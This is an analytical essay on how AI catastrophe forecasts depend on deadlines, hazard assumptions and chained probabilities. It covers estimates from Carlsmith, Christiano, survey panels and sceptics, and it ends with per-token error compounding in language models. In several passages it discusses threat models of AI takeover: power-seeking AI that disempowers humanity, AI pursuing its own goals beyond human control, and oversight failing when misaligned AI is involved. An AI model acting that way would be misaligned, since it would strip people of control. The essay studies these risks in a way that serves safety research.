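How the event is defined can matter as much as the date. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in damage, which is far less severe than extinction.

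News reports sometimes attach one person's number to another person's deadline. On resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hubinger then gave a probability for the next ten years. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined the two into a forecast that neither person had made.

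### Converting between a decade, a century and "ever"

The table converts 10% over three different periods, assuming a constant hazard:

| Statement | Hazard per year | Over a decade | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% per century | 0.105% | 1.05% | 10% |
| 10% per decade | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |
| 10% per year | 10.5% | 65% | 99.997% |

The 65% comes from the chance of getting through ten decades in a row, which is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%.

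This conversion can also show that two estimates agree. Ord's 10% by 2120 and Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 both imply a hazard of roughly 0.1% a year, because Ord's figure is twice as high but covers about twice as many years.

A probability that AI "ever" causes a catastrophe can't be converted this way. Even a small constant hazard makes a catastrophe certain if it lasts forever. Anyone who gives a 10% chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe must therefore expect the danger to fade, so that the yearly hazards over the whole future add up to 0.105. They may think, for example, that people will learn to control AI, or that an AI which proves safe will help to keep later ones safe. Without knowing when they expect the danger to pass, a reader can't work out how much of the 10% falls in the next decade.

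### When the risk clusters around the arrival of advanced AI

A constant hazard suits accidents that could happen in any year. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and even odds that it would come by 2035 if it came at all. Together, these imply a 31% chance by 2035, which matches the result from a constant hazard fitted to the 2050 figure.

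When a catastrophe depends on one new technology, the risk can be concentrated in a short period. Suppose advanced AI arrives in 2032 and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that year, with no danger before or after. The probability of catastrophe is then zero by the end of 2031, 20% by the end of 2032 and still 20% by 2100. Treating the 20% as a constant annual risk from the end of 2026 to 2100 would give 1.2% by 2030, which is too high, and 2.7% by 2035, which is far too low.

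Forecasters don't know the year of arrival, so their probabilities rise more gradually, but the deadline still matters mainly because advanced AI may or may not arrive before it. The tournament's medians fit this pattern:

| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, more than 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
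| AI experts, more than 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

With a constant hazard, the extinction figures for 2100 alone would imply a 0.31% chance by 2030 for the AI experts, about 16 times what they said, and 0.039% for the superforecasters, about 390 times what they said. For the wider catastrophe, the experts' medians imply a hazard of about 0.04% a year up to 2030, 0.24% a year from then to 2050, and 0.15% a year afterwards. These rates are rough, because the median for each date may come from a different person.

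Assuming that AI arrives early should therefore raise the near-term probabilities by the largest factor, and it did on the 2026 panel. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in the probability of a global catastrophe. That is right for a catastrophe by 2100 and for one by 2050, where the medians are 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. But for a catastrophe by 2030, the medians are 1% and 0.08%, a ratio of 12.5.

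Forecasters also disagree about how long the danger would last. After the 2022 tournament, some participants estimated the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' median was 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, so they put most of the risk in the first few decades. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3% between those dates, which suggests a longer period of danger. But these questions covered extinction from any cause, so part of the rise may not be due to AI.

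### Whether people take the deadline into account

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that directly tested the effect of a deadline. One group estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added.

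| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers varied so much that the 1.8-point gap between the means could be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 3.9 points). The researchers may have ignored the deadline, or they may have had a good reason to give similar answers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the danger comes with such machines, most of it falls within a century, and the deadline should make little difference.

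But the researchers expected the automation of every occupation much later, though it sounds like almost the same thing. They gave it a 50% chance only by 2116. Anyone who tied the danger to this milestone should have roughly halved their answer when given a deadline of a century. The survey therefore can't show whether people ignore deadlines. A question about the next ten years would have been a better test.

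Other results from the survey are harder to explain as consistent beliefs. A third group, of 661 researchers, estimated the chance of the same outcome through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the median was 10%, twice as high as for the broader question, and the mean was 19.4%. This change of wording affected the estimates more than the deadline did.

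When researchers assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, their mean probability of an outcome as bad as extinction was 9%, compared with 16.2% without that assumption. This is odd, because one would expect the assumption to make a catastrophe more likely. The format may be partly responsible, since the 9% question asked people to divide 100% among several outcomes, from very good to very bad.

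Researchers' forecasts also depended on whether they were asked for probabilities or dates. Some estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Others estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both methods should give the same curve, but the probability reached 50% after 34 years with the first and 17 years with the second. Assuming a constant hazard, these correspond to 2.0% and 4.1% a year. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

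People do give different probabilities for short and long periods when they see both. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 80% within 30 years. The tournament's forecasters gave figures for three dates and also raised them substantially from one date to the next. Asking each person about at least two deadlines therefore reveals much more about when they expect the danger than asking different people about different deadlines.

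The choice of respondents can affect the answer more than the wording or the deadline. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the survey's undated question before the talks began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and their question specified "unimpeded" AI advances, so the comparison doesn't show that opinion has shifted since 2023.

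### Whether a date makes the number meaningful

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a P(doom) describes only the speaker's state of mind. When a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, we can check how often their other 17% forecasts come true. Human extinction has no set of similar events to check against. One could treat it as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe for a whole species, and each comparison gives a different number. Someone who says 30% can claim to have been right whatever happens. A P(doom) also has "no settlement date on which the estimate is tested".

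A deadline solves the last problem, but how much that helps depends on the probability given. Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and another gives 5%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the second forecaster will have given that outcome 19 times the probability the first did, which is strong evidence in the second's favour. If the two forecasts were 10% and 1%, the ratio would be only 1.1, and the same outcome would hardly help us choose between them. A deadline therefore makes an extreme forecast testable but does little to help us test one as moderate as Hubinger's.

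Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve sooner, but this hasn't settled the dispute so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction by 2100 or the AI experts' 3%, which is about eight times as high.

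An unprecedented event can have a well-founded probability. Astronomers could estimate the chance of an asteroid hitting a planet that had never been hit, because they understand orbits. AI researchers have no agreed theory of how advanced AI would behave, so their estimates depend far more on personal assumptions. Such estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between two versions of a question. People who had first seen examples of the odds of other unlikely events gave the lower estimates.

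The objection is therefore valid against anyone who treats 10% as a measured rate, like a figure in a mortality table, but it doesn't justify ignoring the numbers altogether. Readers can still use dated estimates to see how far two people disagree and to check whether one person's beliefs are consistent, neither of which they can do with an undated P(doom).

### Updating a forecast when nothing happens

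A forecast with a fixed deadline should change as the deadline approaches. Let *F*(*t*) be the original probability of a catastrophe by time *t*. If none has happened by time *s*, the probability of one between then and the deadline *T* is

(*F*(*T*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*))

If the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 10% and the hazard is constant, the chance of one by the original deadline falls to 5.1% after five years without a catastrophe. A forecast that always covers "the next ten years" would still be 10%, because its deadline has moved five years later.

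If the danger comes with advanced AI, the right update after some years without a catastrophe depends on why none has happened. Suppose that advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years, spread evenly over them, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe as soon as it arrives. The probability of a catastrophe within the decade is again 10%. The table shows how this probability should change after five years without a catastrophe.

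| What happened in the first five years | Catastrophe by the original deadline |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI did not arrive | 6.7% |
| Advanced AI arrived and did no harm | About zero |
| Constant hazard, whatever happened | 5.1% |

In the first case, the chance that advanced AI arrives before the deadline has dropped from a half to a third, so the forecast is now 20% of a third, or 6.7%. It has fallen only because less time is left. If advanced AI arrives later, it will still have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, because the years without it provided no evidence that it is safe.

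Paul Christiano's November 2026 warning can be checked in this way, but only with a probability that some reports left out. Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports this sentence without a probability. In that form, the claim has a deadline of November 2029, but "high" could mean 10% or 60%, so nobody can calculate how much a year without a takeover should lower the risk.

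Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes more of the lecture, including the number. Christiano said that if AI development continues as fast as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". Christiano hoped that the real risk was lower, because governments might slow development down. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can't stop them. A takeover might kill many people, but it is a broader category than extinction, so Christiano's estimate isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's or Turner's figures.

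A week later, Christiano gave a figure for a shorter period, telling Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* that the chance of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions both this figure and the three-year warning. Combining the 10% with the coin flip would be wrong, because the 10% allows for the possibility that developers slow down. Christiano said the one-year risk would be significantly higher at full speed.

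A constant hazard that gives a 50% chance of takeover over three years gives a 21% chance in the first year. Christiano's figure for the first year of full-speed development is probably between 10% and 21%, since the lecture placed much of the three-year risk beyond the next 6 to 12 months. If that year passes without a takeover, the chance of one by November 2029 should fall from 50% to between 37% and 44%, assuming no other evidence.

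Other evidence could easily matter more than a year without a catastrophe. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, that is a reason to expect it later, but not to think it will be safer. If it has arrived and remained under human control for some time, the estimated probability of catastrophe should fall much further.

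If AI development continues at full speed for all three years without a takeover, a sceptic who gave takeover a 1% chance will have assigned the actual outcome about twice the probability that Christiano did, which would be modest evidence for the sceptic's view. A new warning in 2027 about "the next three years" would have a 2030 deadline and need separate scoring. If governments or companies do slow development, the condition on Christiano's estimate won't be met, and three years without a takeover won't be evidence for or against it.

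## Multiplying probabilities that refer to different periods

Some forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. The chance that every step happens is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The result has a clear meaning only if all the probabilities use the same deadline, and a reader who replaces one of them can easily introduce a different deadline by mistake.

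### Six premises and one deadline

Carlsmith (2021) gave the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. It concerns AI systems that can plan, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Carlsmith wrote "By 2070" above all six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

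| Premise | Probability | What the 2070 deadline applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | The date they become feasible |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Conditions once they are feasible |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Conditions once they are feasible |
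| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The date of the damage |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | The date of the disempowerment |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Nothing, since this is a judgement of value |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises, and found that low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to several premises can produce a change that large. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the product.

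### Replacing one probability in the chain

Many readers now think AI systems like these will certainly be feasible well before 2070. Setting the first premise to 100% raises the product to 7.9%. That is the chance of catastrophe by 2070 if the systems become feasible at some unknown date before then. It includes cases where they become feasible in 2068, leaving two years for the damage and the disempowerment.

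A reader who expects the systems by 2030 should therefore change the later premises too. Suppose Carlsmith's 65% is split evenly between early and late arrivals. The 26% combined probability of premises 4 and 5 could then be an average of 36% for early arrivals and 16% for late ones. If so, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is 11% for early arrivals and 5% for late ones, instead of 8% for both. An early arrival would also leave less time for safety research, which could raise the probability of the third premise.

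Changing the deadline of one premise causes more trouble. In the table below, the 30% and the 60% are invented for illustration.

| Change | Product | What the product measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | Catastrophe by 2070 |
| Premise 1 becomes "by 2040", at 30% | 2.4% | Systems feasible by 2040, then catastrophe by 2070 |
| Premise 5 becomes "eventually", at 60% | 7.7% | Damage by 2070, then disempowerment at any later date |

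The 2.4% is too high to be the risk by 2040, because the other premises still have until 2070 to come true. It might also be too low as the risk by 2070 from systems that arrive by 2040, since those systems leave more time than average for the other premises to come true. The 7.7% is neither the risk by 2070 nor the risk of a catastrophe ever happening, because it leaves out systems that first cause serious damage after 2070. Carlsmith warned that the numbers were "for 2070 in particular" and that a later date would raise them. The estimate of 5% by 2070 still describes what Carlsmith believed in 2021, but multiplying probabilities with different deadlines usually gives a number that isn't the risk anyone wanted to know.

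### Which event comes first

A chain of probabilities treats events like a series of coin flips, each going well or badly, and leaves out their order. Order matters if people could find a lasting way to make advanced AI safe. A solution found in 2050 prevents a catastrophe in 2060 but not one in 2040, even though both cases involve the same two events.

Suppose that catastrophe has a constant hazard *a* of 1% a year and a lasting solution has a constant hazard *b* of 4% a year, and that whichever happens first rules out the other. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*). Adding up the chance of catastrophe at each moment until a deadline *T* gives

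*P* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*T*))

With no deadline, the second part becomes 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Within 20 years it is 12.6%. Two simpler calculations get the 20-year figure wrong in opposite directions:

| Method | Catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Ignore the solution | 18.1% |
| Multiply 18.1% by the 44.9% chance that no solution comes in 20 years | 8.1% |
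| Let the two events race | 12.6% |

The 18.1% includes catastrophes that a solution would have prevented, and the 8.1% leaves out catastrophes that happen before a solution would have been found.

The eventual 20% depends only on the ratio of the two hazards, so it is the same whether they are per year or per month. Doubling both hazards also leaves it unchanged, but raises the chance of catastrophe within 20 years to 17.3%. Halving only the catastrophe hazard, to 0.5% a year, lowers the eventual chance to 11%.

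A forecaster can allow for such a race when choosing the probabilities in a chain. Carlsmith did something like this for the third premise, noting that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety. But the chain doesn't include a calculation of the effect, so a reader who changes the date of one event can't use it to work out which event would come first.

### A race built on Carlsmith's model

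An entry in a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, put time into a model much like Carlsmith's. The entrant, who had taught modelling in health economics, let three outcomes compete:

- an unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government, or people using AI deliberately to cause mass death
- a catastrophe caused by AI that is out of human control
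- a solution to alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend, so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI falls to zero.

The probabilities and dates came from the entrant's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on the question's wording, and alignment in 2060. In a model that used only these medians, alignment would always come a few years too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment to come first. The entrant therefore ran thousands of simulations with dates drawn from the individual answers, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

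Part of that drop is probability that moved to nuclear war, totalitarian rule and other disasters that came first, so it is not good news. Inventing the AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, because people had more time to solve alignment.

The entrant listed several weaknesses. The model treats alignment as a single event and assumes that the obstacle is time, though it could be money or expertise. Some of the survey's questions were ambiguous, and the entrant assumed that people who gave no date for alignment thought it impossible. The survey also didn't ask for the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, although the model assumes that the AI is invented by then. The 9.8% is therefore closer in meaning to Carlsmith's 8% than to the original 5%, but it has no deadline for the catastrophe.

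When the survey's respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe, they may already have allowed for the chance that somebody solves alignment first. If so, the model counts that chance twice, and 6.7% is too low. The model supports the claim that the order of events can change an estimate by about a third, but it gives little reason to prefer 6.7% to 9.8%.

A different structure could also raise the figure. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected that Carlsmith's framing is about avoiding a catastrophe, when the real goal is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. In the two-event race, the chance of catastrophe within 20 years is 12.6% and the chance of a lasting solution is 50.6%. In the remaining 36.8% of cases, neither has happened and the danger continues. Counting these cases as successes leaves out another 7.4 percentage points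 of risk, because the eventual chance of catastrophe is 20%.

Safety might also require more than one advance. If it takes two in succession, each with a hazard of 4% a year, people have to win the race twice. Their chance of doing so is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the eventual risk rises from 20% to 36%. The 20-year risk rises from 12.6% to 16.9%. But if either of two advances would be enough, the risk falls. The contest entrant tried a version of this by adding a reliable test for unsafe AI as a second route to safety, and the risk from AI dropped further. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people need all the advances that could save them or just one.

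### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Sceptics multiply long chains too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, entered the same contest with an estimate of 0.4%. The contest's definition, which they call transformative AGI, is AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They divided the path to it into ten steps:

| Step | Probability |
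|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widespread | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
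| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

All ten steps have the same deadline, and each probability assumes that the steps above it succeed. The steps don't need to happen in this order, because the multiplication rule works for any order. As written, the calculation passes both tests.

It is less certain whether the numbers reflect those conditions. In the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum post that presented the paper, a critic objected that the argument was unnecessarily conjunctive, meaning that it required too many things to be true together. The critic compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives one chance in 32 instead of the correct one in two.

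One of the paper's two authors replied that the probabilities are conditional on earlier steps, and that some would have been far lower otherwise. This answers the charge that the paper treats related events as unrelated, but not the critic's example. The five numbers in the example are independent, so making their probabilities conditional would change nothing. The mistake in the example is requiring something unnecessary, since one very high number can make up for a low one. Very efficient algorithms could similarly make up for scarce chips. The critic later conceded that the paper allows for this in its estimate of running costs, but still couldn't tell what the earlier 60% and 40% were for.

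The author conceded that the learning step is "heavily entangled" with the date when AGI is developed. If that happened in 2038, developers would have only about four years to train it to do nearly every human job, but if it happened today, learning speed would not be an obstacle. The 40% is therefore an average over early and late dates, like Carlsmith's later premises. For someone who expects the algorithms soon, the second step also becomes more likely, and probably the third, fourth and fifth, so they can't just replace the 60% with 100%. That change alone would raise the result from 0.4% to 0.7%. If the first three steps were certain and the others unchanged, the result would be 10.4%.

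In another exchange about *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a defender of the estimate argued that if an early AGI takes between 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP to train, it can't help build the chips and power plants for its own training. This raised the question of whether the paper's conditions would hold for the whole period or mainly for its last years. The argument is fair for the first such system, but not for what follows it. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold each year from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they would reach the lower figure around the end of 2030 and the higher one in early 2038. The first date leaves AI about 12 years to speed up the remaining steps before 2043, and the second leaves about five.

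Delays are hard to fit into a list of yes-or-no steps. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count only delays that push transformative AGI past 2042, and they accept that their scenarios may overlap. Suppose transformative AGI is on course for 2038 when a war and a depression each cause a three-year delay. Neither delay alone would push it past 2042. If the delays coincide, it arrives in 2041, but if one follows the other, it arrives in 2044. Multiplying two separate chances of derailment can't distinguish these cases.

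Even if the derailments overlap, however, the estimate stays below 1%. The first five steps alone give 1.06%, and the five possible derailments reduce it to 0.40%. If the derailments overlapped as much as possible, so that the less likely ones occurred only in cases where the most likely one also occurred, the result would be 0.74%. The claim of "less than 1%" therefore depends mainly on the first five steps.

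Those steps look much less secure than in 2023. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect an AI researcher that outperforms humans in 2027, if nobody slows development down. Even if that is several years too early, AI would have a decade or more to work on robots, chips and running costs before 2043. Transformative AGI by then is still not certain, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a high bar that includes physical work. But their argument for a probability below 1% is considerably weaker, because its later probabilities were averages over a period in which useful AI help might have come very late.

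### Barriers that must hold for thousands of years

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity could survive. They describe four barriers, any one of which would be enough:

- technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it so
- alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity
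- oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail. A reader who gives each barrier a 50% chance of working, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. An optimist who gives each barrier 90% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 65.6%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is therefore 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but the optimist's chance of survival (99.99%) is only 2.9 times the pessimist's (34.4%).

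Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival over "a few thousand years", and their definition of destruction includes a lasting loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. If a research ban has the same chance of ending every year, a 50% chance of lasting 2,000 years means a yearly chance of ending of 0.035%. If it instead had a 50% chance of lasting 50 years, its chance of lasting 2,000 years would be about one in a trillion. Someone who thinks a ban has an even chance of holding "for the foreseeable future" therefore can't put 50% into this calculation.

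Oversight has the same problem. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has a 95% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 13.5% chance of lasting 2,000. With the other three barriers fixed at 50%, the chance of destruction is 0.6% over 50 years and 10.8% over 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues themselves argue that small risks add up over millennia, and they expect dangerous periods to recur whenever AI gains new abilities faster than safety methods improve. Their case against oversight is therefore much stronger over thousands of years than over the next few decades.

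They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, for example, at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight need at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk at or below 5%. This reasoning holds for the period they chose, but it doesn't support a 5% risk in the next ten years.

Grossi (2025) argued in *What are the odds?* that the barriers depend on one another. Much oversight of powerful AI would probably rely on other AI systems, which would be no use if alignment had failed. If half of all oversight methods rely on AI in this way, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed drops from 50% to 25%. The chance of destruction then rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. Grossi calls this "roughly a 33% increase", but it is a 50% increase, since 3.125 percentage points is half of 6.25. If some oversight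 methods also depend on a successful ban, the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%.

These results don't expose an error in the original multiplication. Grossi uses the same formula, and Cappelen and colleagues had already asked for the chance that each barrier works if the earlier ones have failed. Grossi corrects one of the inputs, giving a good reason to think that 50% is too high for oversight.

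Grossi's point about time is harder to fit into the formula. A ban could last for years and then fail. If funding for safety research had run out in the meantime, people would have to control powerful AI with outdated methods. Grossi also suggests that the AI might see the attempted ban as a sign that humans are a threat to it.

A ban that eventually fails could also reduce the risk. In the race between a 1% annual hazard of catastrophe and a 4% annual hazard of a lasting solution, suppose a 20-year ban removes the danger while safety research continues at full speed. The chance of finding the solution before the ban ends is then 55%, and the eventual risk falls from 20% to 9%. If the ban stops safety research as well, it only postpones the same 20% risk. The survival-stories calculation counts all these bans as failures because none lasts for thousands of years, so the reader has to adjust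 the probabilities for alignment and oversight separately.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

Every extra factor below 100% makes a product smaller. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will reach a total of at most about 35% with ten steps, or about 12% with twenty. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith listed three ways it can happen. People may give later premises too little probability because they fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier ones were true. They may hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false, as when developers deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy.

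The same bias can affect lists of ways to survive. Grossi considered adding a fifth barrier for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.39%. The two calculations describe the same world and differ only in how finely the unknown is divided. Grossi concludes that no number for the unknown barrier has a sensible basis.

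In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and argued that "means are misleading" when the probabilities in a chain are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose two premises each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, and 25% is the right probability for someone who has to bet on the outcome. A low median can show that most plausible versions of a model give a low risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring the version that gives 81%.

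In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to the general objection by saying that a forecaster who estimates a conclusion all at once may not notice how many things it requires. As a check, the report includes a shorter version of the argument with only three premises. Carlsmith gave 65% to the systems becoming feasible by 2070, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and 20% to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the longer version's 5.1%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't distort the result, because Carlsmith already knew the longer version's answer and was trying to be consistent. A better check would be to give the two versions to different people, with the same deadline in both.

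## Failure rates per token, per task, per user and per year

Probabilities of catastrophe are judgements, but developers can measure how often an AI system fails. To turn a failure rate into a risk, multiply it by exposure, the number of chances the system has to fail. The two must share a unit, so a rate per query needs a number of queries and a rate per user needs a number of users. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million and people send it a billion queries a day, the expected number of dangerous answers is

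10<sup>−6</sup> per query × 10<sup>9</sup> queries per day = 1,000 per day

A company that sends the same model 1,000 queries a day would get one dangerous answer about every three years.

A rate per attempt can also differ greatly from a rate per person. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests run by a security startup, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to make models break their rules. Only 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8% chance, anyone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, and the average participant made over 1,200. Success must have depended heavily on who was trying, how often and against which model, so you can't calculate either percentage from the other.

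### LeCun's argument from errors per token

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used an error rate per token to argue that today's language models have a basic flaw. As LeCun explained in 2024 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, each token has some chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

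(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". The conclusion was strong too: PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun as saying that these models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate *e* is the same for every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if *e* is 1%, and about every 700 tokens if *e* is 0.1%.

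Counting steps instead of tokens makes no difference if *e* is converted to a per-step rate. At 0.1% per token, a 10,000-token answer has a 0.0045% chance of containing no errors. If the answer is divided into 100 steps of 100 tokens, each step has a 9.5% chance of containing an error, and the chance of an error-free answer is still 0.0045%. Keeping *e* at 0.1% while reducing *n* to 100 would give 90%, which is wrong because it applies a per-token rate to a number of steps.

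Counting decisions does change the result, because it rests on a different claim about which errors matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only 5% to 10% of tokens are "key" ones that depend on distant context, such as factual claims and logical steps, and that errors elsewhere are rare and mostly harmless. The table compares this idea with LeCun's, using an error rate of 0.1% throughout. In the last row, a model that has gone wrong has a 1% chance of recovering at each token.

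| Assumption | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token can ruin the answer | 37% | 0.0045% | About zero |
| Only 9% of tokens can | 91% | 41% | 0.012% |
| 90 key tokens at first, growing with the square root of length | 91% | 75% | 41% |
| Any token can, but the model can recover | 91% | 91% | 91% |

If key tokens are a fixed share of the text, the decline is still exponential, only 11 times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler decline by assuming, without having measured it, that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. Allowing for recovery makes a bigger difference, because it stops the decline altogether.

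### Whether models recover from errors

A model that writes one token at a time can't normally delete an earlier token. It can, but doesn't always, write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from a corrected version, although *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the inability to delete tokens as a reason why an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), models reliably fix errors they are told came from someone else, but miss the same errors in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89%.

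In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a very simple task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. Without written reasoning, even the best of the smaller models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps, whereas a constant 1% error rate would have taken 69 steps to do so. Seeing their own earlier mistakes made the models more likely to err again, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic for them.

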